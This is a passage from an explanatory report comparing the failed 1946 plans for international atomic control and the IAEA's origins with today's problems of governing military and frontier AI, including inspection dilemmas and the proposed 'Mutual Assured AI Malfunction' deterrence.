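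The consultants proposed to ban activities regardless of their purpose. If only an international body may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation whatever its owner says about the ore, so inspectors only have to find it. The same rule would cover enrichment plants and reactors that make plutonium. A secret programme would need all of these, and the consultants thought that an effort big enough to be a threat "should be impossible to hide".

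This reasoning depended on uranium. The consultants were confident that nobody could start a chain reaction on a useful scale without it. Even thorium was useful only to someone who already had a fair amount of uranium. Geologists believed that rich deposits of both metals occurred only under special conditions, so there seemed to be a limited number of places to watch. The physics has held up, but Summerscales notes that by the 1950s uranium had proved more abundant than people had believed, and controlling every mine was no longer workable.

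### Dangerous and safe activities

The consultants did not want an international body to run everything. They called an activity dangerous if it solved, or with small changes could solve, one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough fissile material, and turning that material into a weapon. On this test the dangerous activities were:

- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium;
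- enriching uranium;
- running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it;
- research on atomic explosives.

States and companies could do the rest under licence. The clearest example was using radioactive tracers in medicine and science. Small research reactors were also safe, because they would hold and make too little fissile material for a bomb.

Power reactors were a harder case, but the consultants would have allowed a type that burned denatured fuel and had no room for extra uranium or thorium, so that it used up fissile material without making more. A state that seized the fuel would have to shut the reactor down, clean the fuel of radioactive waste, remove the denaturant and build a weapons plant. The consultants thought the state might need two or three years to make a few bombs.

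The safe reactors would depend on dangerous plants for their fuel, and those plants would generate power as a by-product. The consultants estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one from a dangerous reactor, so about half of the world's atomic power would remain an international monopoly. They also expected discoveries to move the line between safe and dangerous, so someone would have to keep redrawing it.

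### What the Atomic Development Authority would do

The new body, which the consultants called the Atomic Development Authority, would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines and refineries, and own the stockpiles, the enrichment plants and the plutonium reactors, including the American ones at Oak Ridge and Hanford. It would lease denatured fuel to licensed users, and because it would still own the fuel, its staff would have a right to visit them.

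The Authority would also do research, even on the atomic weapons it was meant to abolish, because the consultants thought that only the best-informed organisation in the field could recognise a new route to a bomb. They also expected interesting work to attract good people. The Authority's staff would do much of the inspection in the course of other jobs. Geologists surveying for ore would notice secret mines, and engineers advising a power station would see how its operators used the fuel. If staff had no right to enter a place, the Authority might take its evidence to the International Court of Justice, which could ask the state concerned for access. The consultants did not say what should happen if the state refused.

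An international owner could not defend its plants against the army of the country around them, and a UN guard would be little more than a token. The consultants therefore proposed to spread plants and stockpiles among nations so that none had an advantage. If a state seized those on its territory, the other states would have an unmistakable warning and similar plants with which to respond. The Authority would also keep stocks small and, where it could, in forms unsuitable for bombs.

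The drawback of this arrangement was that several countries would have plants able to make bombs, when in 1946 only the United States did. The consultants accepted this because they expected the American monopoly to end anyway, within five to twenty years. Other countries could not feel safe while all the plants were in the United States, and might build their own in secret. But the arrangement did more to keep states from falling behind than to prevent an arms race, because after a seizure all of them would have had reason to start making bombs at once.

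The Authority would take control in stages, first of raw materials, then of production plants and finally of explosives. The United States would disclose its secrets in the same order. Acheson's committee estimated that the disclosures required during the first negotiations might take a year off a capable rival's five-year effort. The report set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. If the plan collapsed halfway, the United States would still have plants on its own soil, which the consultants presented to American readers as an advantage.

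### Denaturing

The consultants relied on denaturing, which meant adding an isotope to spoil nuclear material for bombs, to widen the range of activities that states could safely run themselves. Newspapers exaggerated its importance, and on 9 April 1946 the State Department issued a clarifying press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). In it, twelve Manhattan Project scientists explained that ordinary chemistry could not remove the added isotope. The twelve included Oppenheimer and a former member of Franck's committee, Glenn Seaborg.

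The twelve scientists were more cautious than the report, in which the consultants had written that no known method could make an effective bomb from denatured material unless someone first removed the denaturant. The scientists conceded that with some materials a bomb would still be possible, though much weaker. They estimated that building a separation plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. A state that had already built such a plant in secret would need only months, so they advised against counting on even a year's delay.

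Wu wrote in 1972 that the principle of denaturing remained undemonstrated in practice, which is truer of plutonium than of uranium. Ordinary power-station uranium is in effect denatured, because it contains too much uranium-238 to explode. But it gives a head start to anyone who enriches it further, and modern centrifuge plants are much smaller and easier to hide than the wartime works at Oak Ridge. For plutonium the denaturant would be plutonium-240, which gives off neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early and spoil the explosion. Weapon designers learned to cope with this, and in 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made with the lower grade of plutonium associated with power reactors.

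Without reliable denaturing, many of the reactors the consultants had called safe would have needed close supervision. The Authority would then have had to run more of the industry itself or rely on the kind of inspection the consultants distrusted.

### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier and adviser to several presidents, to present the American plan. Congress trusted him, and Wu suggests the administration hoped this would give it more freedom to negotiate. Baruch picked bankers and a mining engineer as his main advisers. The consultants declined to continue under him, partly because they wanted to be free to criticise him.

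On 14 June 1946 Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, told the commission's first meeting that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He kept the Atomic Development Authority, its monopoly of weapons research and the spreading of plants among countries. His largest addition was punishment, on which the consultants had proposed almost nothing. Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties for five offences:

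- possessing or using an atomic bomb;
- possessing or separating material fit for one;
- seizing a plant that the Authority owned or licensed;
- interfering with the Authority's work;
- running dangerous projects without a licence or in breach of one.

Baruch proposed that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. He limited this change to atomic energy and justified it by the need for speed. Once the Authority had built plants around the world, he warned, a state that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He did not say what the penalties should be or who would impose them on a great power.

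Baruch also reduced what the Authority would own. His mining adviser, Fred Searls, doubted that it could manage every source of uranium, and mining companies lobbied against international ownership. Another adviser, the banker John Hancock, argued that a country would never hand over mines that mattered to its economy just because they also yielded some uranium. So Baruch proposed that the Authority have "dominion" over uranium and thorium, a vague word that allowed mines to stay in national or private hands under the Authority's supervision. The Authority would manage the dangerous plants and own what they produced, but not necessarily own the plants themselves. This made the plan easier for mining companies to accept but more dependent on inspectors, who would have to watch legal mines for diverted ore. Acheson had warned Hancock that the Soviet government would not accept inspection as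 the main safeguard.

The consultants' plan already included an early survey of the world's uranium and thorium. Baruch made more depend on this survey, because he held that nobody could plan fairly for producing and distributing the materials until all countries knew where the deposits were. A state with secret deposits would therefore have to reveal them near the beginning.

The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the control system was working and the penalties were in place. The consultants had left this timing to the government.

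The Acheson-Lilienthal Report rejected any system that rested on national good faith. Its plan was to make a violation so visible that other states would act in their own defence. Baruch wanted a legal guarantee that they would act. Summerscales contrasts the report's "trust-based" regulation with Baruch's reliance on enforcement, but that description overstates how much the report relied on trust.

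### Gromyko's ban

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, reversed the order. In *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946), he asked states to promise never to use atomic weapons, to forbid making or keeping them, and to destroy all stocks within three months. Each state would pass its own laws to punish violators.

Gromyko also proposed two committees, according to a same-day cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946). One would deal with the exchange of scientific information, including industrial methods and the location of raw materials. The other would work on preventing the harmful use of atomic energy, including by policing production and devising sanctions. Gromyko thus accepted some kind of control in principle but left its form for later. He defended the rule of unanimity among the great powers,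 and Wu quotes him urging the commission to resist any attempt to undermine it. The historian Joseph Nogee, also quoted by Wu, thought the Soviet proposals "constituted no plan at all", only a few principles.

When delegates asked how he would make the ban effective, Gromyko pointed to the conventions against poison gas, according to *Soviet's Proposal*, a July 1946 newspaper report on Papers Past. The example was reasonable because the main powers had largely refrained from using gas in the Second World War, but the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only its use, and states kept stocks with which they could have retaliated. The precedent therefore gave no reason to think that states would keep a promise to own no weapons if nobody was checking. In 1946 only the United States had bombs to destroy, and the Soviet Union was secretly working on its own.

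The table compares the American consultants' design with the two plans that governments put to the commission.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ownership** | Authority owns or leases uranium and thorium deposits; owns refineries, enrichment plants, plutonium reactors and stockpiles | Authority manages dangerous plants and owns their output; "dominion" over ores, but mines may stay national or private | No international ownership |
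| **Inspection** | Mostly a by-product of the Authority's own work, plus a search for illegal mines and plants | Authority inspects licensed activities and has free access | Methods left to a committee |
| **Order of steps** | Raw materials, then production plants, then explosives | Stages fixed by charter, with an early survey of uranium and thorium | Ban and destruction first, control afterwards |
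| **Enforcement** | Clear warning, then action by other states; no set penalties | Swift penalties for five offences, with no veto | National laws; committee to consider sanctions; veto stays |
| **Existing bombs** | United States gives them up at a stage still to be decided | Disposal once control and penalties are working | Destruction within three months |

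## Why did the 1946 plans fail, and does military AI face the same obstacles?

The UN Atomic Energy Commission never produced a treaty. Most of its members adopted the main principles of the American plan in December 1946, but the Soviet Union would not accept them, and by May 1948 the commission admitted it was deadlocked. In public, the two governments argued about who should give something up first. The underlying problems were that Stalin wanted his own bomb, many American officials wanted to keep theirs, and neither government could safely let the other inspect its forces closely. Efforts to govern military AI face several of the same obstacles. No country has a monopoly on military AI like the one the United States had on the bomb in 1946, but governing it involves some difficulties that the bomb did not.

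### From the December vote to dissolution

The commission's experts agreed more easily than its diplomats. By October 1946 its Scientific and Technical Committee, which included Soviet scientists, had found no technical reason why control could not work. On 5 December Baruch introduced a resolution setting out his principles and began pressing for a decision. Gromyko stopped taking part in the debate on 17 December, saying he needed more time for study. A working committee then approved everything except the clauses on the veto, which it left to the full commission.

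The commission voted ten to none on 30 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to Kihss's (1946) New York Herald Tribune article, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The Australian Delegation, United Nations, cabled the same result home that evening. The Security Council, where Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote, had not yet received the commission's report, which was on its agenda on 14 February (UN Security Council, *Hundred and Sixth Meeting*, 1947). The Soviet Union had a veto in the Council but not in the commission.

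Kihss was too hopeful in thinking that the only major disagreement left was Baruch's refusal to allow a veto over punishments. The Australian cable lists two further Soviet objections. Gromyko wanted the control system placed under the Security Council, and he still wanted the ban on weapons to come first. He did accept that inspectors could take day-to-day decisions by majority vote. The veto probably got more attention than it deserved, because Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the only real sanction for a breakdown of the agreement would have been the threat of war.

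In March 1947 the Security Council urged the UN Atomic Energy Commission to prepare a draft treaty. The commission sent a second report in September. Its *Third Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council*, dated 17 May 1948, begins by admitting that the commission "has reached an impasse" and cannot draft the treaty.

By then American diplomats were mainly addressing world opinion. The US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the United States Representative* (1948) told the delegation to use the UN Security Council debate to publicize the soundness of the majority plan and the Soviet refusal. It also explained what to do after a Soviet veto. If the Soviet Union unexpectedly voted yes, the Council was to adjourn while the delegation waited for further orders. On 22 June the Council voted nine to two for the American resolution, but the Soviet vote against it was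 a veto. The Council then voted nine to none to send the three reports to the General Assembly. The Ukrainian delegate, whose republic had its own UN seat but followed Moscow, told the Council that suspending the commission's work was meant to wreck the Assembly's resolutions on eliminating atomic weapons.

The Assembly asked for more talks. Wu dates their suspension to November 1949, two months after Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. Through resolution 502 (VI), the Assembly dissolved the commission on 11 January 1952, the date given in the UN Security Council's *Resolution of 30 January 1952* (1952). A new Disarmament Commission took over its work and that of a related body on conventional arms.

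### Who gives something up first

Everyone accepted that control would have to arrive in stages, but each stage would disadvantage one side more than the other. The early survey of uranium and thorium in Baruch's plan would have revealed the Soviet deposits while the United States still had its bombs and was free to make more. If the United States had then withdrawn, it would have lost little and learned a great deal. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto".

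Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, recognised the problem in July 1946, when he wrote to the president that the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. The United States had bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases around the world. Wallace complained that Washington was asking to see both Soviet cards before deciding "whether we want to continue to play the game". Truman dismissed him in September after he publicly criticised policy towards the Soviet Union.

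Gromyko's sequence was just as one-sided, because the Soviet Union could have kept its secrets until after the United States had destroyed its bombs. In Moscow in December 1945, the State Department had offered a looser timetable that let work on one stage begin before the previous stage was complete. This would have reduced the problem but not removed it, because the two sides held different kinds of assets, and a state cannot take back information such as the location of its mines once it has revealed it.

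The argument continued after the commission had ceased to be useful. The United Nations' *Political and Security Questions* records the debate on its replacement. In late 1951 the United States proposed that states disclose their forces and weapons in stages, beginning with the least secret. To answer the charge that the stages were a trick, the American delegate suggested that the new commission could decide when to move from one stage to the next by administrative decision rather than political vote. The Soviet delegation again asked for an unconditional ban first. It also proposed that inspectors visit all weapons plants immediately after states concluded a convention, which was more inspection than Gromyko had offered in June 1946.

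Matched steps should be easier to design for military AI, because the United States and China both have advanced models and armed forces that use them, so each could declare similar things at the same time. The last step, destroying the models, would be harder. A government can dismantle a bomb in front of witnesses, but if it deletes a model, nobody can be sure that it has not kept a copy of the weights. A country asked to open its data centres early, in return for its rival destroying a model later, would therefore have good reason to refuse.

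### Inspection that reveals too much

The Franck Report blamed the lack of agreement on a lack of mutual trust. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) disputes this kind of explanation, because a state that could see everything its rival did would catch any cheating at once and would not need to trust it. The paper argues that states don't open their territory to each other because inspectors looking for forbidden weapons also learn other things that would help in a war.

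In a model of arms control, one state might arm and another monitors it. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack or build up its own forces. If deterring cheating requires more openness than this limit allows, there is no deal.

An example with invented numbers, much simpler than the model itself, shows how this can happen. Suppose a state gains 30 points if it cheats unnoticed and loses 20 if its rival finds out. It will keep the deal only if the chance of detection, *p*, satisfies 20*p* ≥ 30(1 − *p*), so *p* must be at least 60 per cent. The rival values the deal at 50 points. It values an attack at 30 points if it knows nothing about the other state's forces, plus 4 points for every 10 percentage points of detection, because the same inspectors also find targets. Above 50 per cent detection, the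 rival would rather attack. The deal fails because any chance of detection high enough to deter cheating also makes the rival prefer to attack.

If a new sensor gives away half as much, an attack at 60 per cent detection is worth only 42 points, and the deal holds. It still holds if the prize for successful cheating rises from 30 points to 80. The required detection then rises to 80 per cent, but an attack is worth only 46 points. Coe and Vaynman's most surprising result is that this holds generally. If monitoring revealed nothing else of military value, states could always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat.

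The Cold War provides some good evidence for the theory. In a 1951 report, the CIA warned that more thorough inspection would catch more Soviet concealment but also expose more American secrets. The first agreement to limit strategic missiles, in 1972, became possible after satellites allowed each side to count the other's silos without sending inspectors. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for intermediate-range missiles, then concluded it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower inspections, including a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Coe and Vaynman chose their cases, which also include Iraq before 2003 and the great powers between the world wars, so the theory may fit other cases less well. But these arms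 races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

In 1946 the American and Soviet governments both had secrets to protect. Inspectors in the Soviet Union would have found the plants that American bombers would need to hit, and some American generals were arguing for such an attack. The United States was hiding how few bombs it had, and it still had only 13 at the end of 1947. Talks could also have helped the Soviet bomb programme. Soviet engineers were struggling with their first reactor in early 1946, and even a translation of the American government's published history of its bomb project was useful to them. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given Washington enough information without appearing to threaten the survival of the Soviet state.

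Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be worst for capabilities that are small, quick to produce, similar to civilian goods and kept alongside other secrets. In their example, warships are far easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons. Targeting software resembles the cyber weapons because it runs on classified networks, and an inspector who examined it closely enough to judge its autonomy might also learn which targets it looks for and how to fool it.

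Training a frontier model is more like making fissile material than assembling bombs. Coe and Vaynman consider fissile material production easier to inspect because the plants are large and few. Civilian companies own most of the data centres, and the theory predicts that inspectors do less harm at civilian sites. That advantage shrinks as the armed forces move their own work into the same buildings.

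Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could help if it told each side only whether the other was complying. Both sides would have to trust it. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation in 1946, thought that any international control body would probably be American in reality.

### Plans that fix a lead

The Soviet government had reasons to distrust Baruch's plan. The United States and its friends dominated the Security Council, and the other great powers all voted with Baruch in December. The plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop work on a bomb near the beginning, but let the United States keep its bombs until near the end. Even after that, American engineers would have known how to build a bomb and Soviet engineers, at least officially, would not.

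Boudreaux and colleagues, in a 2025 RAND study that Hatz summarises, treat this as the main reason for the Soviet refusal. They contrast it with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated and signed. They argue that the treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both saw a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, because neither expected to gain much from new nuclear powers. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would look like and what they would gain from restraint.

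Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how US defense secretary Robert McNamara expected that eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973, and how Washington and Moscow tacitly worked together to prevent this. Their fear of other countries mattered at least as much as their fear of each other. Mutual vulnerability may have made cooperation possible, but the prospect of a nuclear West Germany gave Moscow a reason to want it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also preserved a lead, since it let five states keep their bombs and barred other members from acquiring them. Many countries accepted those terms. The lesson from 1946 is therefore limited to great powers, which will not agree to stay behind their main rival if they can catch up, though smaller states sometimes will.

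Critics of AI limits in the United States make the opposite complaint. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China is behind in foundation models (the large general-purpose models that other AI products are built on) and in the hardware to run them, so it would benefit from slowing everyone else while it speeds up. This describes a motive but doesn't prove what Chinese officials intend. The argument can be true of some agreements while Boudreaux and colleagues are right about others. The leader objects to a ceiling it has nearly reached, because the follower can then catch up. A freeze that leaves each side with what it already has prevents this, which is why the follower objects to it. For the Soviet Union, Baruch's plan would have been worse than a freeze for many years, because the United States could have gone on making bombs.

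Limits on particular uses avoid some of this. If both countries agreed to keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, the agreement would not lock in either country's lead in frontier models.

### What Moscow and Washington wanted

After August 1945 Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb. He had little fear of an arms race and thought he could catch up or compensate with larger conventional forces. One historian estimates that the Soviet project cost more than the American one in absolute terms, although the Soviet Union was poorer and much of it lay in ruins. Stalin also opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. About forty years later Gromyko said he had no doubt that Stalin would have insisted on a Soviet bomb, because Stalin understood that Truman would not give up the American ones.

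American support for international control was broad but shallow. Many officials thought that only the bomb could protect Western Europe, because the army was sending its soldiers home while the Soviet Union kept about 175 divisions. Groves would have given up the bomb only after an enforceable end to war. Others expected the monopoly to help in diplomacy. Baruch himself came to believe that America could get what it wanted by insisting, because "after all, we've got it and they haven't" (quoted in Williams, 2005, *The Quick and the Dead*).

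This attitude seemed safe to officials because they overestimated the American lead. Groves put it at one or two decades, far longer than Bush and Conant had expected, and in 1948 he compared the two countries' industries to an oxcart and an automobile. An American war plan of the time assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. If the administration had expected a Soviet test in 1949, it might have offered more in 1946, but it might also have considered a preventive attack more seriously.

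Zaidi and Dafoe write that by the middle of 1946 the US administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda, as was the Soviet government. Each wanted the other to take the blame for the failure of the talks, and the Soviet government also hoped to learn about the American programme.

This makes public support for limits on military AI hard to interpret. A government that expects to win a competition can get credit for backing an agreement it knows its rival will reject. A better test is whether it will accept a limit on its own forces. The Pentagon's refusal to let Anthropic write two such limits into a contract suggests a low tolerance for outside restraint, though a treaty, unlike a supplier's contract, would also bind a rival. Competition also weakens commitment. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection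 from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Miles Brundage argues that developers are already cutting corners as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

### Domestic politics and secrecy

American scientists were the strongest supporters of international control, but in 1946 they spent most of their energy on a domestic dispute over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, thought this left them little time to examine the American proposal to the United Nations. The dispute also divided them, because Bush, Conant and Oppenheimer supported a military-backed bill that most of the younger scientists opposed. The law Congress passed that summer gave control to civilians. It also prohibited sharing information on industrial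 uses with other countries until Congress was satisfied with international safeguards, while Baruch was offering to share it in stages.

Truman chose Baruch to please Congress. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that someone who knew more about the subject and was more interested in it might have done better. They describe the whole process as muddling through.

Secrecy made the muddle worse. Groves based his belief that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium partly on a secret programme to buy up the world's supply, and few people knew enough to challenge him. Negotiators risked revealing this programme whenever they discussed raw materials. After news broke in February 1946 that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had been collecting atomic secrets, voters who had favoured sharing information became easier to alarm.

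In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe described AI as more international, more widely held and more public than atomic energy had been. That is still true of much of the basic science, but not of the models on the Pentagon's classified networks or the tests that would show how well they work. Officials who believe their country has a long lead in military AI may be relying on estimates that outsiders cannot check, as Truman's officials did.

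### Could it have gone differently?

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined": there were enough separate causes that removing one or two would not have saved the plan. Better policymaking in Washington would probably have changed little. They think success would have required a very different history, and offer five possibilities:

- The Soviet Union might have accepted a junior position. One historian, Vladislav Zubok, speculates that this could have followed if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945.
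- The two countries might have had fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia.
- They might have been equal in both nuclear and conventional forces, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find.
- Their leaders might have cared far more about the long-term danger of an arms race.
- The United States might have stopped the Soviet programme by force or threats.

Even a clever diplomat could not have introduced any of these in 1946. But the third is closer to the current position of the United States and China in AI than to that of the two superpowers then. The first depends on an accident, though such accidents do sometimes happen. Jane Vaynman, Coe's co-author, argues in a book that changes of leadership and social unrest can make arms control between enemies more likely, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

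Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that 1946 is a single case, and that one large shock might have changed the outcome. They therefore advise studying how people made their decisions and putting less weight on the result. This is slightly at odds with their own verdict that failure was overdetermined, which is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. The evidence on Stalin supports that verdict, but historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

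If they are right, we can learn less about AI from this history than its critics and admirers tend to assume. When several causes would each have been enough to defeat a plan, its failure doesn't show which one was decisive. Unfair staging might have ruined an agreement between two willing governments, or they might have negotiated a way around it. We can't tell from the 1946 talks, because the governments were not willing.

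Other writers assign more blame to one side. The historian Shane Maddock, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite as an alternative view, calls Baruch's plan an "obvious propaganda ploy". Wu faulted the United States for relying too heavily on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, on whom Zaidi and Dafoe rely for the Soviet side, emphasise Stalin's determination to have the bomb, while Williams blames both governments.

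Baruch is most open to criticism for how he negotiated. He could have dropped the veto clause or delayed the survey, and he chose to hold a vote that he knew would not win over Moscow. The failure itself is easier to blame on Stalin, because even a more generous American plan would have needed inspectors in the Soviet Union. A better offer would still have tested whether he would refuse, and it would have given later historians more evidence.

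### Differences in incentives

Some of the incentives surrounding AI had no close equivalent in 1946. Governments then owned nearly all the important atomic plants, whereas companies own most frontier AI, so a treaty would work only if each government made its companies obey. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that American companies would more or less comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that its own side did not. That is a serious problem for any agreement without monitoring. But private ownership also gives governments more sources of evidence, since companies have customers, investors and employees who change firms. A covert military programme would also still need scarce chips.

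AI is also worth far more to civilians than atomic energy was in 1946, when no nuclear power station existed. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that states may want to curb military competition in a technology without limiting its valuable civilian uses. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a commentary published by AI Frontiers, goes further and warns that the nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. This is a good argument against treating all advanced AI like plutonium. It is a weaker argument against limiting AI in weapons or nuclear command, because those limits would barely affect hospitals and software companies.

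Several works in Hatz's review stress that AI has caused no disaster comparable to Hiroshima, so governments do not agree on how dangerous it is. The destruction of two cities did help make radical proposals respectable, much as Compton had expected. Yet the governments of 1946 had all seen what the bomb could do, and they still failed to agree. Fear of the bomb gave them a reason to negotiate, but it also made Stalin want one. An AI disaster might likewise convince some governments that they need better military AI.

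Zaidi and Dafoe identify another difference, which may matter more in the long run. Once a state has enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after any attack, additional ones add little. They see no such limit for AI. If every improvement brings a further military advantage, a state can never be content with what it has, and agreeing to stop will always seem to mean giving up an advantage.

Nuclear weapons and AI differ less in this respect than they seem to. The superpowers kept building nuclear weapons after they reached the plateau. The world's stockpile had passed 10,000 by 1959 and kept rising for decades. Some military uses of AI may also have plateaus. Software that already identifies nearly every tank in a photograph would gain little from a better model, at least until the other side improves its camouflage. The lack of a plateau is mainly a problem for limits on frontier AI, where nobody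 knows what the next model will make possible.

James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the Perry World House collection, argues that even AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, a country that fell behind in AI could still deter an attack, so a lead would be worth less than many people fear and restraint would be easier. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps sees the danger in the long period before AGI arrives, when governments are uncertain what their rivals have and may miscalculate. Both could be right, since a state may act rashly because it doubts its nuclear weapons keep it safe, even if they do.

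### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different route to restraint, one that requires no treaty, in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. As Hatz explains, their "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" applies the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, under which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return, to bids for superintelligence. Rivals might first spy on such a project and covertly sabotage a training run, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally fire missiles at data centres. The paper presents this as how great powers would already respond to such a bid, and also advises on keeping the standoff stable.

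Critics object that deterrence works only if a rival notices the project in time. A nuclear attack is hard to miss, but a training run for a dangerous model may look much like a commercial one. Defenders reply that deterrence has never needed perfect information. Large data centres are visible, companies leak, and a government that thinks it will probably be caught may decide not to try. This reply is reasonable for projects that need enormous amounts of compute, but weaker if progress comes from better algorithms, which a small team can develop without building large facilities.

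Another objection is that no clear line separates ordinary research from a bid for dominance, so a nervous government might strike too early. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose drawing the line at AI systems that carry out AI research largely by themselves, at a pace people cannot follow. But companies have been automating their research gradually, so rivals could disagree about when someone had crossed it.

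Sabotage also only delays an AI project. A government that loses a data centre can restart from a saved copy of the weights, whereas it cannot restore a city destroyed by a hydrogen bomb. Defenders of sabotage answer that saboteurs can strike repeatedly, and that delay leaves time for talks. Threatening sabotage is still destabilising because it puts pressure on states to act early. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it can wait if its missiles are well protected. A state that threatens to stop a project must act before the project succeeds or lose its chance.

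The 1940s offer a partial test of this kind of threat. While the United States had a nuclear monopoly, several generals and journalists called for a preventive war on the Soviet Union, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted Washington at least to threaten one. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum requiring Moscow to accept the Baruch plan or have its atomic plants bombed. Truman never issued one. Planners did not know where the plants were, the United States had few bombs, the public was tired of war, and the Red Army could have overrun much of Europe in response. Stalin went ahead with his programme. A state that wants to deter a rival's AI project would need better intelligence and a more believable threat than the United States had then.

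The idea has little bearing on the military AI already in use, because nobody would bomb a data centre to stop drones from recognising targets such as petrol stations. For frontier AI, it faces the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. Two governments that wanted to avoid sabotage could let inspectors confirm that neither was trying to build superintelligence, but the inspectors would then know which data centres mattered most, how they were protected, and where an attack would do the most damage.

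## How was the IAEA founded, and what may it do?

The IAEA grew out of a December 1953 speech in which President Dwight Eisenhower asked the nuclear powers to give some of their fissile material to an international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful use. By the time the Agency opened in Vienna in 1957, the plan to distribute this material had been nearly abandoned. The Agency promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checks that countries under its safeguards do not divert it to military purposes. It has no general power to limit nuclear weapons.

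### The end of the monopoly

By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had the atomic bomb too. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a fission bomb boosted with some fusion fuel, which American officials took for a hydrogen bomb.

Reactors were spreading too. As Fischer recounts in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), Norway and the Netherlands had taken no part in the Manhattan Project, yet their joint reactor started up in 1951 and showed that they could make plutonium. Canada was running a large research reactor, and Britain and the Soviet Union were starting work on power stations. The 1946 law stopped American companies from sharing what they knew, and the companies feared losing foreign customers to the British and Canadians.

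The kind of control proposed in 1946 had also become harder. Both superpowers had been making fissile material for years, and American officials doubted that inspectors could still confirm that neither had hidden any.

In 1952 the State Department asked a panel led by Oppenheimer for advice. The panel wanted the government to tell Americans frankly about the arms race and to seek limits that would leave neither side afraid of a decisive surprise attack. Eisenhower's speechwriter wrote drafts based on this advice, but they described little except catastrophe. In September 1953 the president apparently came upon the idea of a common pool of fissile material, which gave him something hopeful to propose.

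### A bank for fissile material

In *Atoms for Peace*, Eisenhower (1953) asked "the governments principally involved" to contribute uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to a new agency under the United Nations. The agency would store and guard this "bank". Its experts would use the material in farming and medicine, and above all to generate electricity for "the power-starved areas of the world".

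He stressed that governments could start "without the irritations and mutual suspicions" that came with worldwide inspection. A state could contribute material while keeping its plants closed to foreigners, which avoided the conflict between inspection and secrecy that had helped defeat the Baruch plan. The first contributions would be small. According to Fischer's *Looking back* (1987), these contributions were supposed to leave neither superpower with enough material for a knockout blow over time, and a freeze on new production, monitored by the agency, would follow.

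A bank of this kind reduces arsenals only if governments contribute material faster than they produce it. Checking this would have required inspecting the production plants, which would have brought back the problem that Eisenhower had avoided. The United States also had far more warheads than the Soviet Union in 1952, about 1,200 to about 50. If each had given up the material for 40 bombs, the United States would have lost 3 per cent of its arsenal and the Soviet Union 80 per cent. Eisenhower left the ratio of contributions to private talks.

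The bank could have done little for disarmament with the material that countries eventually pledged. The United States offered 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and promised to match whatever others gave. The Soviet Union offered 50 kilograms, roughly as much as the Hiroshima bomb contained, and Britain offered 20. Meanwhile, the American arsenal grew to 18,700 warheads by 1960 and the Soviet arsenal to 1,700.

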